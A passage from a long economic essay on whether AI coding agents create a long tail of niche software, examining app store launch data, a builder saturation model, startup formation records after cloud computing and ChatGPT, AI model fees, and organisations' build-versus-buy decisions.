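The result for releases is less certain. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code's adopters, but the estimates for OpenAI's Codex and Copilot's supervised agent were close to zero and not statistically significant. Claude Code may be the better tool, or its adopters may have been more skilled developers.

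The study also provides less evidence about newcomers than a test of the long-tail theory needs. Demirer and colleagues could measure releases only for developers who had already published one in the 11 weeks before adoption, and many releases are updates to an existing program. They left out Replit and Lovable, which are aimed mainly at people who don't program. The 20% increase therefore covers experienced publishers and excludes, for example, a pharmacist or driving instructor who used an agent to make a first program. Supervised agents did, however, raise commits more among less active developers, by 217% in the least active quarter and 62% in the most active.

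The developers in the sample had adopted their tools by December 2025, and the tools have also improved since. The gains of Claude Code's earliest users rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger model in November 2025. At METR's doubling rate, the time horizon has since grown about eightfold.

### Why so little of the code becomes software

Demirer and colleagues describe software production as a chain in which lines go into files, files into commits, and so on up to a release. At each stage, someone has to assemble and check the previous stage's work. How much extra code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. If it is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, just as a taxi firm that buys ten times as many cars but hires no more drivers carries no more passengers. If it is well above one,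 plenty of one input can largely replace the other.

Their estimate for software is 0.25, which is close to the taxi firm. Extra code is of limited use unless people spend more effort reviewing it. With their other estimate, that a 1% rise in the output of one stage initially raises the next stage's output by 0.75%, the model becomes:

> 1 ÷ (growth at the next stage)³ = 0.75 ÷ (growth at this stage)³ + 0.25

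The formula expresses growth as a multiple, so a doubling is 2. If a tool lets a developer write ten times as much code, the right-hand side is 0.75 ÷ 1,000 + 0.25, or 0.25075, and the output of finished files rises to 1.59 times its original level. With unlimited code, the first term would vanish and the multiple would still be 1.59. If the formula is applied through the four remaining stages, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%.

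Supervised agents raised releases by 20% because they also help with the stages after coding, for instance by summarising changes for reviewers. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as agents take over more of those stages.

The 0.25 is a rough estimate. The economists fitted both of the model's numbers to the six autocomplete results in the table, and they call the exercise suggestive. The formula also assumes that people put the same effort into the later stages, but a developer who writes code faster can spend the time saved on testing, so the true ceiling is probably above 9%.

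Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of 300 million work events, including code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but not all of the gain reached the firms' software output. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

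### New apps and the people who use them

Demirer and colleagues then looked at four places where people get software: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store for browser extensions, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs. They recorded when each program first appeared and, except on SourceForge, measured its use over the next three months. Apple doesn't publish downloads, so they counted ratings for App Store apps instead.

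| Store | New programs a month, earlier | New programs a month, spring 2026 | Share with almost no users, over 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 | 79% to 86% (fewer than 10 ratings) |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | about 60,000 | small rise (fewer than 100 downloads) |
| Chrome Web Store | 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 | 18% to 31% (fewer than 10 downloads) |
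| SourceForge | little change | little change | no data |

The number of new apps on Google Play had been declining for years, but it stopped falling and recovered modestly. Releases of Chrome extensions began to accelerate in 2024, before coding agents, perhaps because extensions are simple enough for autocomplete to help.

The total use of each month's new programs did not rise in any of the three stores with data. It was about the same in 2025 as in 2024 in Apple's and Google's stores, and it kept falling in Chrome's. If the extra apps were a random long tail, use should have risen in proportion to launches, just as launches and successes fell together after the European privacy law. AI-written e-books, by contrast, did add something to what people read.

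Demirer and colleagues offer two possible explanations for this. The extra apps may be weak, because easier coding may have led developers to build apps they once would have judged not worth the trouble, and testing and refining an app still take time. Or the apps may be as good as before but people cannot find them, because search results and lists of popular apps have no more room than they did.

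The data cannot show whether the cause is poor discovery or weak apps. Google's 2014 change to its game categories showed that poor discovery can hold back good niche apps. But TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* reports many complaints about clones of established apps and apps that do not work as advertised, which suggests the apps are weak. Vibecoding means describing a program to an AI tool and accepting the code it writes with little checking. Three months is also a short time for a new app to find its users, and the data cover barely a year of coding agents.

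The largest gap in this evidence is business software and programs that organisations make for their own use, which Demirer and colleagues acknowledge they miss. The four stores carry mostly consumer apps and free tools. The missing software serves the "markets of dozens" that Kraus wrote about in 2005. A subscription program for architects, for example, would normally run in a web browser and never pass through an app store.

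The threshold for an audience is also hard for niche apps to meet. If one user in a hundred leaves a rating, the tool for 300 driving instructors would have three ratings and count among the apps with almost no users.

App releases have accelerated further, according to Sensor Tower's counts. New apps on Apple's store peaked at about 890,000 in 2016 and fell to about 420,000 in 2022. They rose 30% in 2025, to about 600,000, and the first half of 2026 had about 560,000, twice as many as the same months of 2025. Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect?* gives 235,800 for the first quarter of 2026, an increase of 84% from a year earlier. That leaves about 324,000 for the second quarter, more than double the year before. At this pace, the 2026 total will pass a million.

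MacStories' *App Store Chaos* warns that Sensor Tower has no access to Apple's sales data and extrapolates from data it collects itself. Sensor Tower's estimate of new apps still looks sound, because its second-quarter average of about 108,000 a month is close to the 100,000 that Demirer and colleagues found for April.

Downloads from Apple's store grew by only 3% in 2025, to 35.4 billion, and by 2% in the first half of 2026, to 17.6 billion. This slow growth rules out a wave of new hits, but it is weak evidence about demand for niche apps, although commentators have taken it as proof that nobody wants the new ones. The first half of 2026 brought about 280,000 more new apps than the first half of 2025. If each of these extra apps had found 300 users, they would have added 84 million downloads, or 0.5% of the total. Changes in downloads of a few popular apps could hide that completely.

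It is not clear who is making the apps. TechSpot attributes the surge mainly to people with little or no coding experience, but it gives no count, and Pérez is a professional engineer. Apple reviews every app before release, and its review team handled more than 200,000 submissions a week over twelve weeks, according to the German site Apfelpatient. At the first quarter's rate, about 18,000 new apps a week reached the store, so most of the submissions must have been updates, rejected apps or repeat attempts. Much of the reviewers' extra work may therefore come from experienced developers who ship updates faster.

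Apple's gain is uncertain. Appfigures estimates that Apple kept $34 billion of the $114 billion people spent inside apps in 2025. But Eric Seufert, a mobile advertising analyst quoted in The Star, points out that vibecoded apps may carry advertisements instead of selling subscriptions, which are harder to set up, and Apple takes no share of that advertising revenue. Phillip Shoemaker, who ran the store from 2009 to 2016, thinks apps that people use only once do Apple little harm because the store has no limited shelf space. He worries more about junk, and about someone slipping in a harmful app.

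### The builder saturation model

Fast entry with flat use is what one would expect if new apps compete for a fixed amount of attention. In *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets*, Armin Catovic, who directs data and AI at the Swedish software company Funnel, turns that idea into a formula for the number of sellers, or builders. It has four terms:

- A is the total attention that buyers have to give, measured in downloads or hours, for instance.
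- p is the revenue a builder earns from each unit of attention.
- k is the fixed cost of entering the market.
- z is the pull of carrying on as before, with an existing product or with none. It is expressed as the number of new products that would attract the same attention.

Suppose there are B builders with equally good products. They share the attention with each other and with old habits, so each gets A ÷ (B + z). A builder's profit is the revenue from that attention less the cost of entry:

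> profit = pA ÷ (B + z) − k

Under free entry the profit is zero, so pA ÷ (B + z) = k, and rearranging gives:

> number of builders = pA ÷ k − z

In a market where attention is worth $10 million in total and old habits have almost no influence (z is close to zero), an entry cost of $100,000 would leave room for 100 builders, each with revenue of $100,000. If coding agents cut that cost to $10,000, the market would have room for 1,000 builders with $10,000 each, and total revenue would stay at $10 million.

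Catovic presents this as a warning to anyone who expects cheap building to create many successful companies. But the long-tail theory predicts smaller firms, and average profit is zero in both cases. A builder who spends $10,000 and earns $10,000 is no worse off than one who spends $100,000 and earns $100,000, provided that k includes a fair wage for the builder's time.

The same formula supports the long-tail theory more directly when habits are strong. If z is 200 and entry costs $100,000, even a lone newcomer would earn just under $50,000, so nobody enters. Lowering the entry cost to $10,000 opens the market to 800 builders by the formula, and together they take $8 million of the $10 million.

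The entry cost, k, also includes maintenance. In the invented trade of 200 businesses, the program cost $40,000 to build and $120,000 to maintain over three years. If agents cut the build cost by 90% and maintenance costs stayed the same, k would fall from $160,000 to $124,000. The $10 million market would then have room for 80 builders instead of 62, far less than a tenfold increase.

Some builders are better than others, and popular products tend to attract more users because they are popular. Catovic adds both effects to the model and simulates Apple's store with 800,000 publishers and 38 billion downloads. In the version that fits best, the top 1% of publishers get 68.7% of downloads, compared with about 70% in reality. This match is weak support for the model because Catovic chose the strength of the popularity effect to fit, and the real figure comes from a 2016 source. The simulated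 share also differs from the result of the paper's own long-run formula, which would give the top 1% about 92% of publishers' downloads at the same settings.

### Whether attention is fixed

Catovic accepts that attention may grow, for instance if AI systems search and compare products for people, but argues that this would not help the average builder. If A doubled in the example, the number of builders would rise from 1,000 to 2,000 and each would still earn $10,000. This reasoning is correct, but it applies to any trade with free entry, where twice as many customers bring twice as many sellers and the average seller still just covers costs.

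Free entry is doubtful in very small markets. In the invented trade, two sellers who split the customers would both lose money even with no build cost, but a single seller serving all 200 businesses would have $60,000 left after three years. If rivals understand this and stay out, the first firm can keep its profit. Some niche markets may therefore be more profitable for their sellers than large ones with hundreds of competing apps, although one careless rival could eliminate that profit by entering.

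Whether attention is fixed matters much more for buyers. If new products are near-copies that only divide up the same hours, buyers gain almost nothing from lower build costs. They can gain a good deal if the products suit them better, meet a need nobody served before, or save them time.

Apps can match users' needs better without any growth in total use. A hundred people who spend an hour a week on a general exercise app might switch to one designed for wheelchair users, and total use would not change. Demirer and colleagues reject this explanation because better-matched apps would reach at least a modest audience, and the share of apps that do so has fallen. But the number of such apps can rise while their share falls, as it did in the app stores between 2014 and 2018. If Apple's store gained 40,000 apps a month in early 2025, the 21% with at least ten ratings came to 8,400. If 14% of April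 2026's 100,000 new apps had at least ten ratings, they came to 14,000. More apps would then be finding some users while total use stayed flat, which is consistent with better matching. It is also consistent with many interchangeable apps, and ten ratings can come from the developer's friends, so the evidence neither confirms better matching nor rules it out.

If new apps met previously unmet demand, people would use apps more or spend more on them. *App Store-Umsätze* (Schwarzenbach, 2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimate that worldwide revenue from apps other than games rose by 14.6% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, to $24.4 billion, while revenue from games fell by 4.5%, to $19.2 billion. Total revenue therefore grew by about 5%, so people's budgets for apps are evidently not fixed, and money has moved from games to other apps. The main driver was generative AI apps, a category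 that includes general assistants such as ChatGPT. This new demand is for a few very large products and does little to help developers of niche apps such as scrapbooking apps.

There is little sign yet that cheaper development has uncovered a large unmet demand for consumer apps. Catovic's assumption fits this market fairly well, since people already had a wide choice of games and photo apps before 2025 and have limited hours to spend on their phones.

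The assumption fits business tools much less well than games, because a business tool, such as a program for filing prescriptions, is valuable for the time it saves. Suppose a tool saves each of the 200 businesses in the trade two hours a week, and an hour is worth $40. Over fifty working weeks, that is worth $4,000 to each business. If the subscription costs $600 a year, each business gains $3,400 and the whole trade gains $680,000, even if the developer only breaks even. The tool also gives its buyers more free time, so each sale adds to the attention available for other products.

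Choosing a tool still takes attention. A shop owner who spent an hour on each of a hundred similar programs would use up the first year's savings. Most owners will look at two or three, or take the one a colleague recommends. An AI agent that tested all hundred could spare the owner those hours. By Catovic's reasoning, more sellers would then enter until the average seller was again only breaking even, but the owner would still have a better program.

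## New software firms after cloud computing and after AI coding tools

App counts can miss small software firms, such as one selling a program for pharmacies outside the app stores. The seller will usually register a business and may also raise money from investors, so business registrations and investment records offer another way to look for these firms. The records also cover an earlier fall in the cost of starting a software firm, which began in 2006 when Amazon started renting out computing power.

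### Rented servers and cheaper first bets

In the 1990s, founders of internet companies had to buy servers, networking equipment, database software and storage before they had any customers. Launching a first product could cost millions of dollars, according to *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (2017). Amazon Web Services opened a storage service in spring 2006 and a computing service that autumn. Founders could then rent as little storage and computing as they needed and add more as customers arrived.

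A successful firm may eventually pay more to rent servers than to own them. Dropbox kept its customers' files on Amazon's servers until 2015, then moved them to its own machines to save money. The main effect of renting is to make failure cheaper. Suppose a founder needs $200,000 of servers to be ready for success and has one chance in ten of succeeding. Renting costs $10,000 for a trial and another $300,000 if the product takes off. The expected cost is $10,000 + 0.1 × $300,000 = $40,000, a fifth of the cost of buying, but a founder who succeeds pays 55% more than by buying.

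Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, studied how cloud computing changed venture capital, the money that investors put into young firms in return for part of the ownership. Their sample was 8,961 American startups that raised their first round of funding between 2002 and 2010. Cloud computing helped firms that worked mainly online, such as web services and online shops, but did little for makers of drugs or computer chips. They compared the change after 2005 in eight mainly online industries with the change in the others. This comparison cancels out anything that affected all startups equally, such as investors' general mood.

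First rounds in the online industries shrank by 15% to 27% relative to the others, or by $670,000 to $1.3 million. Among firms that survived at least three years, the difference in total money raised had disappeared by the third year. Founders had put off spending until they knew whether the product worked. The number of firms receiving a first round each year rose from about 375 to over 700 in the online industries and from about 350 to 450 in the others.

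An investor who can stop after a failed first stage will accept worse odds when that stage is cheap:

> lowest chance of early success worth funding = cost of the first stage ÷ (expected value after early success − cost of the second stage)

In the paper's example, a startup that passes the first stage needs another $10 million and then has a 40% chance of selling for $100 million. The expected sale value is $40 million, which leaves $30 million after the second investment. If the first stage costs $4 million, the investor needs at least a 4 ÷ 30 = 13.3% chance of early success to break even. If that cost falls to $2 million, 6.7% is enough. A startup with a 10% chance of early success would then go from losing the investor $1 million on average to making $1 million.

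Ewens and colleagues found signs that many of the new firms were long shots, unlikely to succeed but very valuable if they did, rather than simply worse firms let in by cheaper trials. Among startups that raised a second round, those in the online industries gained 15% to 20% more in value between rounds than before, relative to those in other industries. Founding teams in the online industries were also about two years younger, against an average age of 40, and less likely to include anyone who had started a company before. The results did not change when the researchers left out firms connected with iPhone apps, or deals from 2009, when the financial crisis hit venture capital.

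By the end of 2015, 51% of the startups in the sample had gone out of business. Among firms backed by investors active before 2006, the failure rate in the online industries rose by about five percentage points relative to other industries. Across all investors, the increase was one point and within the margin of error. The established investors also became less likely to take board seats, a style of investing nicknamed "spray and pray".

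The number of firms that survived probably rose along with the number that failed. If funding in the online industries had grown only as fast as in the others, investors would have backed about 480 online firms a year, about 220 fewer than they did. Even if six in ten of those 220 extra firms closed, nearly 90 a year survived.

These survivors were mostly not small specialists. The economists' industry counts imply that the number of newly funded firms labelled "software" grew only from about 210 a year to 220. Consumer information services, which include social networks, grew from 34 to 185, and business support services from 69 to 184. Some business support firms may sell specialised software, but the large rise in consumer services suggests products that could spread to millions of people.

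The investor's formula helps explain this. If a niche firm could be sold for at most $30 million, it would be worth $12 million after passing the first stage and would still need $10 million. An investor would then put $2 million into the first stage only if early success were certain. Cheap trials therefore help a niche firm only if it doesn't need an expensive second stage.

The study covers only firms that raised venture capital, so it does not show whether renting servers helped other small software firms grow or survive. A firm with 200 customers and no investors may have gained proportionally more from renting, because it was less able to afford its own servers. Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf advise and invest in Correlation Ventures, a venture fund that supplied some of the data.

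### Firms formed since ChatGPT

Company registrations give a broader picture because they include founders who never meet an investor. Most people who start a business in the United States apply for a federal tax number, and the Census Bureau counts the applications. There were 501,609 in October 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups*), the seventh month in a row above half a million (Duprey, 2026, *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*). Citadel Securities, a trading firm, found that applications had risen 24% since ChatGPT's launch, to 5.6 million in 2025, and had grown fastest in the sectors most exposed to AI (PYMNTS, 2026, *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs*).

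Few applicants expect to employ anyone. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026), 35,695 of June's 531,423 applications (6.7%) gave a date for paying the first wages. The bureau expects 27,867 of October's applicants (5.6%) to have employees within a year. Finder (2026), a financial comparison site, puts the average since 2005 at 10.2%.

*As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies* (Wink, 2026) reports that business applications from people working alone have more than doubled since 2019, a period that includes the pandemic, while applications with planned wages are below their 2019 level. About 6.1% of working Americans own a business full-time, the same share as before the surge. In Wink's imagined example, a home health aide who registers a business to see private clients at weekends counts as a new business even though she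 keeps her old job.

A surge of small software firms might not show up in these numbers. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so 100,000 new full-time software sellers would raise the share of owners by only 0.06 percentage points. The hiring forecast is also a weak guide to the AI period. It comes from a statistical model, and according to the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026), the bureau's records of actual hiring at that time went only as far as the last quarter of 2023. If AI lets founders manage without staff for longer, the forecast will be too high.

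The official category closest to software is "information", which also includes film, broadcasting and telecommunications. It had 10,974 business applications in February 2026, 2.2% of the total. *Business Applications with Planned Wages* (2026), from the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data service FRED, shows that applications in this sector with planned wages fell from 731 in August 2025 to 605 in December. This fall is what one would expect if AI tools were replacing early employees, but the count was already well below its level in July 2004, the earliest month in the series, when there were 1,162 (not seasonally adjusted).

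These counts cannot show whether AI caused any of the growth. In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for a causal effect in Chinese data. They divided China into about 166,000 hexagons of roughly five square kilometres each and mapped more than 12 million firms that registered between 2021 and 2024. A hexagon counted as having AI expertise if someone there had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019. They expected ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, to help most where people already understood AI, so they compared hexagons with and without expertise in the same city during the same quarter.

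After the launch, each hexagon with expertise gained about five more new firms a quarter than the others. That adds up to about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6.0% of all registrations in the country. All the increase came from firms with registered capital below 1 million yuan (about $140,000), while registrations of larger firms fell. The new firms had fewer founders and shareholders, and fewer of their founders had recently started another business. Growth was strongest in fields where firms can easily use AI, such as retail, business services and online platforms.

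The end of China's strict Covid controls in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, could also explain the result, since technology districts may have recovered faster than their neighbours. But when Cai and colleagues ran the same comparison with patents unrelated to AI, the effect largely vanished. If reopening had favoured innovative districts in general, the effect should have appeared there too. The 6.0% could also be too low, since it counts any help that ChatGPT gave to founders in the other hexagons as zero. The data stop at the end of 2024, before coding agents came into wide use, and a registration doesn't show that a firm ever made a sale.

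### Founders working alone

The share of new American startups with a single founder rose from 23.7% in 2019 to 36.3% in the first half of 2025, according to the *Solo Founders Report 2025* from Carta, whose software records who owns shares in a company. Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* gives 31% for 2024 and about 36% for 2025. The share therefore rose by about seven points in the five years to 2024 and by about five in the next year, just as coding agents spread. However, it had doubled over ten years, so the trend started well before ChatGPT.

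Other vendors' figures show a similar trend but very different levels. The payments company Stripe runs Atlas, a service for setting up companies. Solo Founders (2026), a group that promotes single-founder startups, reports that 63% of the new corporations that used Atlas in the second quarter of 2026 had one founder. The Israeli news site CTech reports that altshare, which tracks share ownership as Carta does, found a proportion of nearly a quarter, almost double that of four years earlier. Each vendor counts only its own customers, so none of these figures describes startups in general. Someone starting alone with little money, for example, may choose a cheap online incorporation service and never need software to track shareholders.

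Investors have been slower to back solo founders. Two-founder teams were the most common among startups that raised venture money through Carta in 2025. Startups with one founder received only 14.7% of the cash raised in priced equity rounds, in which investors buy shares at an agreed valuation, according to Carta data cited in *Solo Founder Startup Statistics* (Bonenkamp, 2026). This matters much less to a founder who wants to sell a $600 subscription to 200 businesses than to one who wants to build a very large company.

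### What the new firms earn

Much less is known about what new software firms earn than about how many there are. Elena Verna, who works at Lovable, a tool for building apps from written descriptions, expects millions of what she calls "mom-and-pop" software businesses, run by teachers, estate agents, orthodontists and other people who know a trade well. In *The Mom-and-Pop SaaS era has arrived*, she reports a Lovable study of people who build on its platform. About 80% had no technical background, and 55% had more than eleven years of professional experience. About 80% were building something they meant to make money from, and 35% already had revenue from it.

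The professional experience supports the idea that insiders, who can reach customers cheaply, are among those entering. The 35% is harder to interpret because Verna does not say how much anyone earned or how Lovable chose whom to ask, and people who have given up on the tool are less likely to answer. Websites and landing pages were also among the most common projects, and a plumber can earn revenue through a new website without selling software.

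The niche businesses that Saar describes are hypothetical, and Marco Pérez's stamp app sells to the general public. The best evidence that a firm can survive by serving a small trade would be its customer numbers, price and running costs combined. Without those figures, arithmetic can still show which costs would determine whether such a firm survives.

### Paying for AI models

Coding agents lower the build cost, but some programs made with them add a new marginal cost. If a program calls an AI model while it runs, its owner pays the model's provider each time a customer uses that feature. A program that drafts a pharmacy's letters to insurers needs a model for every letter, while a booking calendar for driving instructors may never need one.

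The invented firm from the break-even example, which charges $600 a year and can win at most 200 customers, shows how much this can matter. Model fees raise the number of customers it needs:

| Model fees per customer per year | Customers needed, build cost $40,000 | Customers needed, build cost $0 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 178 | 133 |
| $60 | 222 | 167 |
| $120 | 296 | 222 |
| $240 | 889 | 667 |

If fees were $10 a month per customer, the firm could not break even in its trade even if the program cost nothing to build. At a build cost of $40,000, it can afford fees of at most $33 per customer a year. Fees are so damaging because they recur. A fee of $100 a year for each of 200 customers adds up to $60,000 over three years, which is the most the firm could have afforded to spend on building the program if there were no fees.

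A few customers can also cost the firm far more than the average. Suppose 90 pharmacies out of 100 each use $20 of AI a year, and the other ten run every document through the program and use $1,000 each. The average is $118, but at a price of $600 the firm loses money on each of the ten. It could charge by use, cap the number of letters or choose a cheaper model. It could also raise the price for everyone, since a pharmacist who saves several hours a month would probably accept $720.

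Once Dropbox was large enough, it bought its own machines instead of renting them. A software firm can similarly run a freely downloadable AI model on its own hardware, but only if it has enough customers to keep the hardware busy. A firm limited to 200 pharmacies will probably keep paying by use.

### Very large companies with very small teams

In a 2024 interview, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a bet among technology executives on the year the first one-person billion-dollar company would appear. Cai and colleagues name the image generator Midjourney, the coding tool Cursor and the search service Perplexity as examples of firms that AI allows to be lean. All three sell to very broad markets, so they belong to the head of the sales curve. *AI正在制造App过剩时代* (2026), an article on the surplus of apps from the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites figures from the venture capital firm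 a16z showing that the typical new unicorn, a private startup worth at least $1 billion, is now only four years old. The figures are evidence of faster growth, but they don't measure how many people these companies employ.

The builder saturation model instead predicts that cheaper entry lowers everyone's returns. Huxiu also cites Sensor Tower's estimate that American app revenue grew by only 2% between December 2024 and August 2026. The monthly number of new iPhone apps roughly doubled over that period, so average revenue per new app almost certainly fell.

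Figures for startups as a whole are less useful here because growth began slowing before coding agents. Silicon Valley Bank, which lends to startups, found that median revenue growth in the technology sectors it tracks fell from between 40% and 70% in early 2022 to between 15% and 30%. It expects about 2,345 American venture-backed firms to fail in 2026, but more than a third of the year's failures were founded between 2019 and 2021, when interest rates were mostly close to zero and money was easy to raise.

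A small firm can earn a lot in a market where most entrants lose money. In the builder saturation model, a $10 million market has room for 100 firms when each spends $100,000 to enter. If one firm with a staff of two takes $9 million, the other 99 share $1 million, or about $10,000 each. The average firm breaks even, but 99 of the 100 lose about $90,000 each. Venture investors can accept these odds because they own shares in many firms, while most founders own only one.

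A trade of 200 businesses can offer a living, though no such prize. With no build cost and no model fees, the invented firm would take in $120,000 a year if it won every customer. Serving them would cost $40,000 a year, and winning them would cost another $20,000 a year if that expense were spread over three years. An owner who also did the maintenance would keep the remaining $60,000. If a second seller took half the trade, each would keep $30,000 and still have to maintain a whole program.

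## Organisations that build their own tools instead of buying

A trade of 200 businesses can support one seller, but many needs belong to a single team or person, and no firm could make a living from those. Suppose a pharmacist spends two hours a week copying prices from a wholesaler's list into an order form. At $40 an hour, that costs about $4,000 a year. If the pharmacist can automate the job with a coding agent in 15 hours and then spends an hour a month on repairs, the program costs $600 to build and $480 a year to maintain. It pays for itself in about two months.

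A firm with that pharmacist as its only customer could never match this. The invented firm in the earlier example spent $40,000 a year on maintenance because a program on sale has to work with every customer's computers, suppliers and habits. The pharmacist's program only has to work in one shop, and the pharmacist spends nothing on finding customers or winning their trust, so a tool built by its user needs only that one user to break even.

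### Spreadsheets and situated software

People without programming skills have made such tools since 1979, when VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, went on sale. Soon after Anderson's article, Mark Long argued in Datamation that VisiCalc had created a long tail of small accounting applications, each with too few buyers to justify a commercial product. His own examples had somewhat more users. One person without technical training spent 12 weeks making a program that helps doctors decide whether to open a surgery centre, and more than 100 groups of doctors used it. Another program took two weeks of work and helped 88 county sheriffs process permits under a new state law. Long worked for the company that sold the tool used to build these programs, so they are probably its best cases.

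The best-known account of software for tiny groups is *Situated Software* (2004) by Clay Shirky, who taught at New York University. In it, Shirky described programs his students designed for particular groups, often of a few dozen people. A later blog post, also titled *Situated Software* (2004), counted the spreadsheet among the earliest examples.

In 2002 two of the students built Teachers on the Run, a site where the 200 or so people on their course could comment on the professors and vote on each other's comments. It collected more than a thousand votes in 24 hours. A national site, RateMyProfessors.com, had offered more features for years, but nobody on the course had bothered to use it. The students' site had advantages that a company could not get, because its users knew the programmers and heard about it through the course mailing list, and its list of professors was already complete.

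A small group can also handle some problems that a commercial program has to solve in code. Two of Shirky's student teams wrote programs for sharing the cost of restaurant orders and bulk purchases. A public website would have needed advance payment or another safeguard against non-payment. The students made it easy to see who owed money and relied on embarrassment to get people to pay.

Shirky thought that conventional web companies needed huge audiences because their software was expensive, and that much of the expense came from making it work for huge audiences. Situated software avoids this problem, but he acknowledged that it is unlikely to be useful elsewhere, may break if the group grows, tends to have a short life and can leave its maker to support it. The short life bothered him least, since companies already spend hundreds of hours on slides for a single meeting.

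Within three months of Anderson's article, Governor's *The Future of Software Development Meets The Long Tail* (2004) connected it with Shirky's essay. Governor also pointed out that Microsoft had long supplied tools that let people build an application for their mother, an example Shirky had used.

Coding agents extend the same habit to people who would never have learned those tools. In *What is Software Worth when Everyone Writes Software?*, the venture investor chudson, who never studied computer science, describes building roughly two dozen agents for regular use at work. They are so specific to one person's needs that hiring a developer would have cost too much, and chudson doubts that any firm would have tried to sell them. In Platformer's *The case for making your own apps*, the developer of Glaze, a tool for making personal apps, says that growing software companies add features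 until their products get in the way. Waldfogel's radio listeners had a similar problem with stations that chose programmes for larger audiences.

### The cost of buying and the cost of building

For an organisation, the alternative to building is often a product already on the market. Malo and colleagues compare the two options for one customer and one job over a fixed number of months. They compare jobs instead of whole products because a company that uses a professional image editor only to crop pictures can do without most of its features. In words, their two formulas are:

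> cost of buying = subscription + integration + administration + lock-in

> cost of building = writing + checking + migration + hosting + maintenance + expected failures

Integration means connecting the product to the customer's other systems, and lock-in is the cost of being tied to the vendor. Checking means testing that the new tool works, and migration means moving existing data and staff to it. Hosting includes fees for any AI model the tool calls while it runs. The last term is the chance of a serious failure multiplied by the damage it would do.

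Malo and his co-authors use the example of a department that pays for a program to record, trim and share screen recordings. They give no figures, so the ones below are invented. The department has 50 people, pays $15 per person per month and values its own developers' time at $100 an hour. The table covers three years.

| Cost over three years | Buying | Building by hand | Building with a coding agent |
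|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $27,000 | – | – |
| Integration | $1,000 | – | – |
| Administration | $1,500 | – | – |
| Lock-in | $500 | – | – |
| Writing the program | – | $40,000 (400 hours) | $3,500 (30 hours and $500 in model fees) |
| Checking | – | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Migration | – | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Hosting | – | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Maintenance, 4 hours a month | – | $14,400 | $14,400 |
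| Expected failures (10% chance of $20,000 damage) | – | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $30,000 | $64,500 | $28,000 |

Building by hand costs more than twice as much as the subscription. With an agent, the department would save $2,000 by building.

Most of the cost of building a tool is fixed, while the cost of a subscription rises with each user. A department therefore has a break-even size, just as a product for sale has a break-even audience. Building by hand breaks even at 114 users, and building with an agent at 47. If the agent wrote the program for free, the break-even size would fall only to 40. Halving the maintenance cost instead would lower it to 33.

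An extra hour of maintenance a month would add $3,600 and make the subscription cheaper. chudson has watched people take on this kind of work after replacing their customer databases with their own programs. They were delighted at first because the program fitted their work exactly. Then parts of it broke, colleagues asked for new features, and whoever had built the first version had to keep developing it on top of their usual job. A subscription partly pays for a vendor that is obliged to do this work.

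Malo and colleagues also describe how the product team at a company called Lucid looked at commercial tools for researching customers, then built one called Archie around its own data. The team reported usage fees, code reviews, security work and uncertainty about upkeep. The account comes from a firm in the same group, which sells software to product teams, and nobody outside has audited the result.

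The formula also includes benefits and drawbacks that are hard to price. If the department would pay $3,000 to keep its recordings off another company's servers, that amount counts in favour of building, while any irritation staff would feel at using a home-made tool counts against it. The researchers expect small, self-contained jobs such as recording a screen or merging PDF files to move in-house before large, regulated systems do.

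A customer can benefit from being able to build a tool even if it buys one instead. If the vendor cut its price from $15 to $13, buying would cost $26,400, less than building. The department would save $3,600 without writing any software. chudson expects similar pressure on the price of any simple product, because customers who believe they could make it themselves will resist paying much for it, even if they never try.

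### What builders and buyers report

*The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase, of a whole product or a single feature, because coding agents enabled it to make its own version. The share was 41% in technology companies and below 20% in both insurance and the public sector. McKinsey collected 1,719 responses in May and June 2026 and put this question only to people whose organisations regularly use AI.

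This is the best sign so far that building affects what organisations buy, but it gives little idea of the size of the effect, because a company that did without one minor feature counts the same as one that replaced its accounting system. McKinsey also didn't check whether the home-made tools worked or how long people kept using them.

Fees for AI models are one reason organisations might stop building their own tools. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said AI operating costs had constrained their use of AI. EY (2026) polled at least 500 senior American decision-makers and reported that most were reconsidering their approach because of these fees, while many were developing custom software in-house.

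Developers describe their work differently from buyers. In a 2026 survey by the programmers' site Stack Overflow, 13,338 users who build software inside organisations said what it was for. According to Malo and colleagues, 77.3% wrote small scripts, 63.0% made internal tools for their team and only 18.6% said they were replacing paid vendors. The respondents chose to take part and do not represent software buyers in general.

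The 18.6% figure is evidence against a mass move away from software vendors, but it is consistent with the long-tail theory. If most home-made tools replace no product, many of them probably meet needs that no vendor served, as the theory predicts when building becomes cheap. However, programmers wrote scripts for their colleagues long before AI, and one year's survey cannot show whether they now write more.

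### Free alternatives and the Craft suite

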